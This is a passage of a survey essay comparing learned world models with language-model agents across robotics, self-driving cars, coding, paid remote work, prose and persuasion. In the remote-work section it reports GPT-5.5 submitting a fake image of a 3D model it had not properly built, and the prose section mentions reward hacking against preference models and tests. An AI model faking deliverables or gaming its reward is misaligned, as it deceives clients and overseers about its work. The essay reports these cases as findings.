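| Method | Positions as in LIBERO | All positions varied | Packing six items, positions varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 20% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2, another VLA | 97% | 20% | 18% |
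| π0.5, positioned by a graph | 85% | 39% | 66% |
| MolmoAct2, positioned by a graph | 70% | 66% | 59% |
| Graph alone | 95% | 97% | 98% |

The comparison isn't equal, because Graph-as-Policy received 3D models of the objects and the range of places where they could be, while the VLAs had trained on demonstrations with almost no variation in position. Still, factory operators usually do know what their robots will handle. The graphs also helped the VLAs by moving the camera above the object before the VLAs took over, which brought the view closer to the views in their training data.

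The grocery graphs reached these success rates on the first attempt, without rehearsal, so the physics engine contributed nothing to them. It mattered for the popcorn task and for speed. Rehearsal raised the number of grocery items fetched per hour from 50 to 124, but Chen and colleagues give the industry standard as 500. In a simulated crate-washing job, a human expert's graph was still slightly more reliable than the agents' graph, succeeding in 148 of 150 trials compared with 143.

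Goldberg is also an author of *CaP-X* and ASPIRE, so much of the evidence for the method comes from one circle of researchers. A separate team, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), tested coding agents in 28 simulated environments in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*. However, they gave the agents the full state of each scene, so the tests did not cover perception.

### Building the simulator from a video

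Engineers normally have to build the simulation themselves, but a coding agent can now do some of that work too. *Video2World* (2026) describes the task in symbols. Given a video v, a simulator S and a set of tools T, the agent A produces a program P:

P = (η, π) ~ A(· | v, S, T)

Here η is the simulated environment and π is the robot's behaviour in it. The agent runs P, compares the result with the video and revises both η and π.

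Goldberg's group tried this with a smartphone video of one robot arm holding a bar while another wiped ink off it with a sponge. *RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each built a working simulation in about an hour, with one physics engine for the robot and another for the soft sponge. The agents practised in a simulation built this way, with sponges of different stiffness and 30 arrangements of the scene. Over 14 revisions, the share of ink the simulated robot wiped off rose from 0% to 100%. The program then completed the task on the real robot.

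In one real trial, however, the robot pushed the bar over. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, relays Goldberg's explanation that the video did not reliably reveal the bar's mass. Mass matters because an object tips when

F × h > m × g × b

where F is the force of the push, h is its height above the table, m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the base. If h is 20 cm and b is 5 cm, an object of 1 kg tips at about 2.5 newtons, and one of 500 g tips at half that. The two can look identical on video until something pushes them hard enough.

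The *RoboSimStudio* paper gives a different cause: the simulation had wrongly fixed the bar's supports in place. The explanations are compatible, because a support fixed to the table can't tip whatever its mass, so the agents had no reason to estimate the mass accurately from the simulation. After receiving a video and a description of the failure, an agent freed the supports, and the revised simulation reproduced the tipping.

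A learned world model couldn't have measured the metal bar's mass from the video either. It might have estimated a plausible mass from other footage of metal bars, but a language model can also estimate one from text about metals. The real trial supplied information that neither model could get from the original recording.

This was a pilot study of a single task, and the researchers judged the match between simulation and reality mainly by eye.

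### A test in working warehouses

Ambi Robotics, a maker of package-sorting robots that Goldberg co-founded, has tried coding agents on robots already in use. Lorica reports that, according to the company, agents analysed 500 events from its operations and developed three candidate fixes in about ten hours. Ambi then tested them for ten days on robots in customers' warehouses. Two lowered throughput, and the third raised it by 4.2 packages an hour. Ambi says it has installed that fix on 30% of its US fleet.

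The Chinese newspaper 科技日报 reports a gain of more than 15,000 packages per robot a year, which is consistent with 4.2 an hour if a robot works about ten hours a day. These figures don't include the robots' usual rate, so they don't show the percentage improvement.

The agents' analysis alone did not identify which fix would work and which two would fail, so Ambi needed trials on real robots. An accurate simulator or world model could have helped by ruling out the bad fixes in advance. The test shows that agents can generate improvements to existing robot software with little effort, but it doesn't compare that software with a learned world model.

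### When a physics engine is enough

Lorica concludes from this work that bounded industrial tasks do not always require learned world models, and that companies selling them should show what they add to a general-purpose model, existing robotics software and a physics engine. That is a reasonable inference for rigid objects in a known workspace, where the results are strongest. He suggests that world models could still reconstruct a scene, fill in physical behaviour that a short video doesn't show or generate variations for stress tests.

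A physics engine is still a model of the world. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, p(s′ | s, a), using equations that people wrote instead of regularities learned from data. Graph-as-Policy uses the engine much as Dreamer 4 uses its world model, to practise before acting. The work is therefore evidence that a language model and a hand-built simulator can replace a *learned* world model, but not that robots can do without prediction.

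Traditional simulators can also replace learned world models when a robot's policy is learned rather than written as a program. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder argues for pretraining robot policies on demonstrations and then improving them by reinforcement learning in traditional simulators.

A hand-built engine is harder to use for cloth and liquids than for rigid objects. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid glass, but a crumpled shirt needs the positions of thousands of points, and its motion depends on how easily the fabric bends and stretches. This makes the shirt difficult to simulate accurately. It is also difficult to script, because a programmer can't easily write a rule for every shape it might take. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that VLAs have had impressive results in folding shirts, and the *GaP*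 paper lists deformable objects, dynamic forces and moving targets as future work.

Coding agents are starting to attempt these harder cases. *PhysCodeGym* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 156 videos that include liquids, deformable objects and wind-driven motion, and finds a trade-off between the quality of the simulations and how many the agents complete. For skills that involve complicated contact, *Demo2Skill* (2026) uses an agent that watches a video of human hands and writes a program in which every operation must work under simulated physics. *Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (2026) uses Graph-as-Policy to develop a program for flipping 24 different objects with two arms, though it starts from exact 3D models of the objects.

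This approach is harder to use in open settings. Graph-as-Policy assumes that someone knows the workspace, the possible objects and their likely positions before the robot starts. A household robot will keep encountering objects that nobody has modelled, and it can't always spend an hour building a simulation before a simple task such as moving a glass.

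## Self-driving cars: which models do which job

A public road is an open setting, because nobody can list in advance everything a car will meet there. Driving is also a favourite example of people who argue for world models, including LeCun with his teenage learner. But a self-driving company has at least three jobs to fill, and they don't all suit the same kind of model:

- Path planning means choosing where the car will go over the next few seconds, and updating that choice constantly.
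- Scene interpretation means working out what an unusual situation implies, such as a vehicle on fire.
- Scenario generation happens off the road, where a model produces situations for training and testing the driving software.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt.

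All three jobs bear on this case, but with very different time limits.

| Job | What a flooded road requires | Time available | Waymo's model for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Brake and stop before the water | A fraction of a second | Sensor Fusion Encoder and World Decoder |
| Scene interpretation | Judge that the road may be impassable | A few seconds at most | Driving VLM |
| Scenario generation | Produce sensor data for flooded streets | Hours or days, before the car sets out | Waymo World Model |

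Suppose a car travels at speed v, takes a time t to decide and then brakes at a rate a. It stops after a distance

d = vt + v²/2a

At 40 mph, a car travels 17.9 metres per second. If a wet road allows braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop once it starts braking. A planner that takes 0.1 seconds to choose an action adds about 2 metres. A model that takes two seconds to generate its reasoning adds 36 metres, which could put the car in the water unless a faster model has already started to slow it down.

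Some world models are fast enough to plan with. *Latent-WAM* (2026) describes a driving WAM that predicts latents instead of video and produces a plan in 107 milliseconds. That measurement comes from an A100, a data-centre GPU, so the time could differ on a car's own computer.

### Inside Waymo's driving system

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model with three main parts. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs a list of objects and latents quickly enough for the car to react immediately. The Driving VLM is a multimodal language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. The World Decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

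Waymo uses the example of a burning vehicle to explain the language model's role. The lane beside the vehicle may be physically clear, so a system that considers only free space could drive past. The Driving VLM can add a signal warning against this, and the car takes another route or turns round. Floodwater poses a similar problem because its flat surface can look like open road and hides how deep it is.

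According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), language models reason well about a scene but are "too slow for real-time control" and too poor at judging space to drive unaided. They therefore supply "hints" to the faster part of the system instead of steering the car. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

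The full-size model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo distills it, training a smaller network with the same overall structure to reproduce the larger model's outputs.

Waymo calls the whole system a "world model", which stretches the functional definition. The World Decoder forecasts other road users' movements, but it is unclear from Waymo's description whether those forecasts change with the path the car is considering. The system falls between composition and merger. Its parts are trained together, but each has its own job, and the finished system isn't meant to write essays or code.

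Waymo has also tried having a language model take over path planning. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) describes a research model that adapts Gemini to turn camera images and navigation instructions directly into a planned path. The system Waymo described in August 2026 gives the language model a narrower role.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a separate model for generating scenarios, the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's controllable video model, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from their developers' own road recordings, so they have little data on events their cars have never encountered. Starting from Genie 3 lets Waymo simulate events such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

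Ordinary video contains no lidar data, however. A lidar unit fires a laser pulse, times its reflection and calculates

distance = speed of light × travel time ÷ 2

Many lidar measurements together form a 3D cloud of points. Waymo trained the model further so that it could use what it had learned from 2D video to produce point clouds that match the company's own sensors. The model can then generate both camera images and lidar data for a scene, and the two have to agree. If the images showed a lorry across the lane and the points showed an empty road, the test would measure how the driving software handles conflicting sensor data rather than a blocked lane.

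Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's driving, rearranging the road layout and other road users, or describing the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. This is a world model in the functional sense because the next sensor readings depend on the car's actions. Engineers can therefore test, for example, whether a car that gave way in a recorded drive could safely have gone first. Waymo says simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene, such as those based on Gaussian splats, stop producing realistic images when the new route strays too far from the original. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

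One example in the announcement was a suburban cul-de-sac under still floodwater, with furniture floating about. Two months later, the car in San Antonio drove into a flood. Being able to generate a flooded street evidently does not guarantee that the cars will respond correctly to one. A quiet cul-de-sac is a different test from a 40 mph road, and developers have to choose which of countless possible scenes to run. The simulation also has to get the consequences right. In its announcement, Waymo describes what the sensors would record, but not whether the simulated car would lose its grip or float. If driving software practised in a simulator where cars crossed deep water unharmed, it could learn to drive into deep water on real roads, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* controller learned in a simulation where the monsters never fired.

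The Decoder noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement.

Waymo partly reverses the usual division of labour. The part derived from a language model helps the car on the road, while the general-purpose world model runs only in the data centre. World modelling still affects the driving, because Waymo trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the car can brake for a flood without first generating video of it.

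### Simulators at Wayve, Nvidia, Tesla and Xiaomi

Wayve, a British company, developed its GAIA world models for the same job away from the road. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAIA-1 turned video, text and actions into tokens and predicted the next one. Its training objective was therefore close to a language model's. A diffusion model then generated the video frames. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) lists much finer controls, including the car's speed and the curve of its path, the country, the weather, the number and type of lanes, and the position and size of each moving road user.

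The newest version, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was pretrained on ten times as much data (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). It can replay a real drive with the car on a different path while keeping the rest of the scene consistent, or show the same drive through the cameras of another vehicle. Wayve says early studies found that results in GAIA-3 closely matched results on real roads. This is the right comparison to make, but all the evidence so far comes from Wayve. A UK government-funded project with the University of Warwick is examining whether generative world models can be used in safety evaluation.

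Nvidia's Alpamayo is a vision-language-action (VLA) model that plans a car's path, while its OmniDreams is a world model that generates the scene around a driving policy in real time as the policy is tested. Nvidia suggests that a model like OmniDreams could also become the backbone of a driving policy, where it would plan paths instead of generating test scenarios.

*HelloWorld* (2026), which describes another driving world model, connects it to Alpamayo 1.5 in a loop:

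1. The world model generates views from the car's cameras.
2. Alpamayo chooses a path for the next short interval.
3. The world model generates what the cameras would see along that path.
4. Alpamayo receives the new views and chooses again.

This setup combines two models, with Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), driving and a world model simulating the road. Errors can compound in both. Once Alpamayo leaves the recorded route, it makes decisions from generated images, while the world model builds on its own earlier output. Waymo still considers this kind of closed-loop simulation essential, because the traffic in a plain recording doesn't respond to what the car does.

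Such loops have to run quickly to be practical. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports a simulator that generates four frames a second for seven cameras on two GPUs. At 40 mph, a car travels about 4.5 metres between those frames. That frame rate may be enough for testing many manoeuvres, but it is coarse for testing how a car responds to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

Tesla's driving system is a single network trained on recordings from its customers' cars. *物理AI重塑智驾* (谢泽锋, 2026), a Chinese column on driving technology, reports that version 12 of the software, released in March 2024, replaced 300,000 lines of handwritten code. Tesla also has a learned simulator. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, described it in October 2025 as a network that predicts future camera views from the current ones and the car's next action. The simulator is therefore another world model used to test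 and train a separate driving network.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes the same use at the Chinese manufacturer, which tests its driving software on generated views. Xiaomi shows 45-second videos from seven cameras, in which lane markings and road signs stay intact. It also uses a public dataset to measure how closely generated video resembles real footage. But the Physics-IQ results showed that a realistic video can still be physically wrong. It might, for example, place a braking car two metres too far away. *Drive&Gen* (2025) addresses this by using a driving model's behaviour to assess how realistic the generated video is.

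### The dispute in China

Chinese companies have argued publicly over whether a car needs a language model. In December 2025, the carmakers XPeng and Li Auto backed vision-language-action models (VLAs), according to LongPort's *XPeng and Li Auto fiercely debate VLA*. Huawei, which supplies driving systems to several manufacturers, and the carmaker Nio backed world models.

All About Industries describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) as translating camera images into words, reasoning about the words and then deciding how to drive. Observers see this as a possible shortcut to advanced automation. Jin Yuzhi, who runs Huawei's car business, prefers to skip the language step and go directly from perception to action. He considers this approach more demanding, but the only one that leads to full autonomy.

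Reasoning in words can slow the model down, because it writes one token at a time, and can lose detail. For example, "Water covers the road ahead" leaves out where the water begins, how deep it is and whether there is room to turn. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites evidence that text a model has already written can draw its attention away from the image. It also cites two driving studies in which written reasoning made planning worse in some situations. It proposes reasoning in latents instead of words.

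But a VLA does not have to put the scene into words before it acts. *BLUE* (2026) tested a driving VLA called SimLingo, which can either write its reasoning first or predict actions directly from its internal representations. Across 44 kinds of simulated scenario, writing the reasoning first made no measurable difference on most routes. On the few others, it made the driving much better or much worse. The best policy would therefore write only when it helps. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they let a language model choose when to run a simulation.

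Developers can also remove language from the car. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes systems in which a large language model supplies explanations or internal features during training and a small visual network does the driving. The small network can learn some of the large model's ability to handle unfamiliar cities and rare manoeuvres, without its delay. This weakens Huawei's objection to language models in general, but not to writing out reasoning while driving at 40 mph. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a company may use language only to explain a decision afterwards, and a convincing explanation is not evidence that language improved the driving.

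Each side also has an argument about data. A language model brings knowledge of fires, floods and police officers that a fleet seldom records, while a world model learns more from each recording. A VLA trained only to choose a path has what *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) calls a "supervision deficit". The correct answer for each example is perhaps a few dozen numbers, whereas a model that also predicts the next images has hundreds of thousands of pixels to get right. Lang Xianpeng, Li Auto's head of autonomous driving, wrote in December 2025 that large-scale real-world data matters more than architecture, according to Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder's Criticism of VLA Model* (2025).

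### Signs of the two camps moving together

The labels are a poor guide to what the companies have built. Cheng notes in *What exactly is a "world model" in smart driving?* that marketing shapes these definitions as much as engineering does. Cheng's examples are the "world foundation model" of XPeng, a leading VLA supporter, Nio's "end-to-end world model" and Huawei's "world action model".

*车模型世界和传统自动驾驶模型有什么区别？* (光电寻常栈, 2026), a self-published Chinese column from August, claims that the industry no longer treats the two approaches as rivals. It lists Li Auto, XPeng, Xiaomi and BYD as combining a VLA with a world model, and Nio, Huawei and the supplier Momenta as keeping a world model at the centre. It describes Huawei's version as building simulated worlds in the cloud and producing actions in the car, which is close to Waymo's separation of scenario generation from path planning. Nio's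 world model is reportedly already in more than 460,000 vehicles.

A self-published column is weak evidence, but research papers support part of its account. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has co-authors at Huawei's central research institute, even though Huawei's car business rejects VLAs. It argues that VLAs lack foresight because they don't model how a scene changes, and that world models are poor at evaluating the futures they generate, so it combines the two. *DriveWorld-VLA* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts both into a shared latent space. *LMGenDrive* (2026) combines an instruction-following language model with a video generator in a single driving system.

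BYD's design, HyWorldVLA, learns by predicting both pixels and latents but uses only the lighter latent part when driving. According to the column, it scored 86.87 on a driving benchmark with added rain, fog and noise, more than 19 points above the best alternative. If that result holds up, it would support the claim that prediction helps most in unfamiliar conditions. But BYD had not put the system into a production car when the column appeared, and much of the apparent convergence is still limited to research papers.

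### Comparisons with the same data or planner

Most of these papers report scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from about 115,000 recorded driving situations. The policy plans a short path, and the benchmark calculates a score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the road, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap before a possible collision, and C comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1, and papers multiply the final score by 100. A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and is perfect on everything else scores 91.7, so a difference of one or two points can reflect slightly bolder driving.

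The benchmark is also non-reactive, meaning that other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. A world model therefore gains no advantage in this test by correctly predicting that another driver will brake if the car pulls out.

*SimWAM* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how much prediction helps. Its path planner reads the activations of a pretrained video generator. The score rose from 86.5 to 88.4 when the generator also learned from driving actions, and to 90.3 when the generator learned to predict future video as well. Learning to predict video therefore added about two points, even though the policy generates no video while driving. Replacing a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator with a 5-billion-parameter one changed the score by only 0.1.

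*AR-WAM* (2026) similarly found that, when the policy could also use its record of past observations, a single predictive pass matched step-by-step generation of the future with less than a quarter of the delay. Both results agree with Fast-WAM's in familiar conditions. Neither shows whether generating a full forecast would help on a road unlike the training data, though Kapoor and colleagues found a large benefit for robot arms in conditions unlike theirs.

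*From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the planner fixed and compared multimodal language models with networks trained only on images as the source of its scene representation. The two kinds did well in different situations, and choosing between paths proposed by both raised the score from 90.8 to 92.1. A faster version used the language model in only 15% of situations, scored 91.0 and had nearly half the delay of the version that always used it. This is good evidence for combining the two kinds of network, and it fits Waymo's decision to combine a fast system with a slower one. But the fast networks were ordinary image encoders, so the comparison doesn't test a world model.

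*DriveVLA-W0* comes closer to testing both approaches together, because it adds prediction of future images to a VLA. The combined model beat VLAs without this prediction, and its advantage grew with more training data, up to a company dataset 680 times the size of NAVSIM. In contrast, Ma and colleagues' robot experiments had suggested that a policy with plenty of earlier training gains less from forecasts. The results may differ because driving recordings are plentiful but contain few dramatic events, so a policy trained only on paths learns little from each extra hour.

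*DriveWAM* (2026) directly compares a WAM with a VLA, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. Over four seconds, DriveWAM's planned path was on average 0.83 metres from the recorded path, and its endpoint was 2.47 metres away. The paper reports substantially larger errors for Alpamayo, which had trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. However, the two models had different training data, and every model in the comparison could use only the front camera, although *HelloWorld* supplies Alpamayo with several views. Distance from the recorded path is also an imperfect measure of good driving. If the recorded driver went round a flood on the left, a plan that stops safely short of the water would score worse than one that follows the driver but clips the water.

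### Why safety records can't identify the better model

Robotaxi records seem to offer a more realistic test than any benchmark. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes, depending on crash severity, than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence about the service as a whole, but it can't show how much the Driving VLM or the simulator contributed, because the cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and a validation layer, and they operate only in areas and conditions that Waymo has approved.

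Waymo's response to the San Antonio flood shows how much of a fleet's safety depends on measures outside the models. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. A fleet that avoids likely floods will have fewer flood accidents even if its models are no better at recognising deep water.

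The restrictions didn't end the problem. On 18 November, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. Stopping before deep water is safer than driving in, but a car that stops in a junction blocks traffic, which wouldn't show up in a count of crashes.

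Failures, like successes, are hard to trace to a particular model. In August, Waymo used a police officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that language models help its cars interpret. In November, it recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles because some had failed to stay stopped for such signals and others had entered closed motorway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The language model may have misread the officer's signals or read them correctly but too late, or the planner may have failed to act on a correct reading. Each fault would need a different fix, and only the first would be evidence that language models interpret such scenes poorly.

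Differences between companies also complicate comparisons. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, while Waymo argues that cameras are not enough. Wayve began carrying passengers in London with Uber in September 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the law requires a human in those cars because of how they are licensed. That person can prevent a crash that the software would have caused. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its motorways in November after three of them drove into construction zones. Later figures will therefore cover a different mix of roads.

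At least in simulation, a company could measure what a model contributes by running the same cars on the same routes with that model switched off. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could test its driving software on thousands of flooded streets with and without the language model's hints.

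## Code, writing and computer use

Language models have advanced so quickly in code partly because a programmer can test a change by running the program. By contrast, a self-driving company that switches off one model in simulation still has to trust the simulator. Being able to run the program also limits what a learned world model can add in coding.

### Why code suits language models

Zidan and colleagues share LeCun's objection that language models work in discrete tokens while the physical world is continuous. The objection is much weaker for programming, because a program already consists of discrete symbols and its text contains all of its instructions. Zidan and colleagues also note that language models generally keep no lasting record of the state of the world, but a coding agent can store that record in files and reread them.

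Code is also plentiful, and much of it comes with explanations, bug reports and a history of changes. The history often records the program before a change, the change itself and whether the result worked. Robotics researchers have to collect that kind of data themselves.

The third advantage is automatic feedback, which makes reinforcement learning practical. A developer gives the model a programming problem with a set of tests, and the model writes several solutions. Each solution i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. A simple version of the training then compares each reward with the group's average:

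Aᵢ = rᵢ − average(r)

Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight solutions pass, the average score is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for each passing solution and −0.25 for each failing one. If all eight fail, A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to read the solutions, so a developer can repeat this millions of times.

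Mathematics has the same advantage when a program can check a proof. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a language that a computer can verify. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

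Prose shares the first two advantages but mostly lacks the third. A computer can check the length of a eulogy or whether a quotation matches its source, but not whether the eulogy would comfort the family. Developers often train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. That provides feedback on many answers, but the language model can learn to earn high rewards without writing well. Tests have a milder version of this problem, since a program can pass them without doing what its user wanted.

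### Time horizons on software tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. If a task takes people a time t, METR estimates a model's chance of success with a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

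*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

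The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth since March 2025 has been above this range, so the similar difficulty of tasks within it can't explain that growth.

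Most of METR's tasks are software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the human times had little prior knowledge of the projects. The 27-hour figure therefore describes something like a newly hired contractor's work. Models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

The November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving at tasks that require judgement too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from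 "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best-documented large job is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had frequent memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) that Zig programmers have to write most cleanup code by hand, while Rust can run cleanup automatically. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

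*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian summary of Sumner's account, reports that the port of Bun converted 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. One agent wrote code, two others looked for errors in it and a fourth applied the fixes. All the existing tests then passed on six platforms, and the team had not removed or skipped any of them. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimated that the work would have taken three engineers about a year.

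The feedback was unusually good. The agents had a working program to copy, a large set of tests and a compiler that rejects many memory errors before the program runs. None of this feedback required a model to predict what the new code would do. A newly designed program is harder to check, because nobody has written down exactly how it should behave.

The tests also missed some errors. The team found 19 things that had stopped working, and says it has fixed them. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly. Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the Rust version still had no numbered release on 27 July, more than two months after the team adopted the code. Over 18 days in July, the number of open change requests from Bun's coding bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475, which suggests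 that the agents were writing changes faster than the team could handle them.

However, the new code was already in wide use. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. According to *AI打工大排行*, a Chinese article on the index (新智元, 2026), human judges compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

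The best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Part of the July increase came from a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the finished files, compared them with the instructions and sent faulty work back. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Human working time predicts difficulty well in programming but not on this index, according to 新智元, so the remaining failures are not simply the longest projects. In June, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI attributed most failures to misunderstanding the client's instructions, leaving out parts of the job, and failing to combine the parts into a coherent whole. She also expected no rapid improvement, as 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026) reports, but November's score shows faster improvement than she expected.

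Work that needs specialist visual software is especially hard to check. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry. AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, so developers can't yet rely on them for rewards the way they rely on tests for code.

A world model might help with some of these projects, since architecture and animation involve space and motion, but it would be little help to an agent that misread the instructions or left out a file.

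Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested those two models and four others, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Blind tests of prose and persuasion

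Literary prose has no equivalent of a test suite, so researchers ask readers to judge it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had AI models and graduates of writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors in short passages. Readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

When the models worked from prompts alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and values above 1 favour the AI. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on each author's complete works raised the ratio to 1.87, so the experts then preferred the AI. These models are more than a year old, and a short passage doesn't test whether a model can sustain a novel. But the improvement came from more training on text, with no automatic test of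 quality and no world model.

Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this with ten British policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). People rated their agreement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The table compares the changes in their ratings with those after a chat about a non-political subject.

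| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the questions, were paid for preparation time and competed for a £1,000 prize. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, with each lead measured within its own study. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave. Canvassers from a fundraising firm increased donations by about 7 pence.

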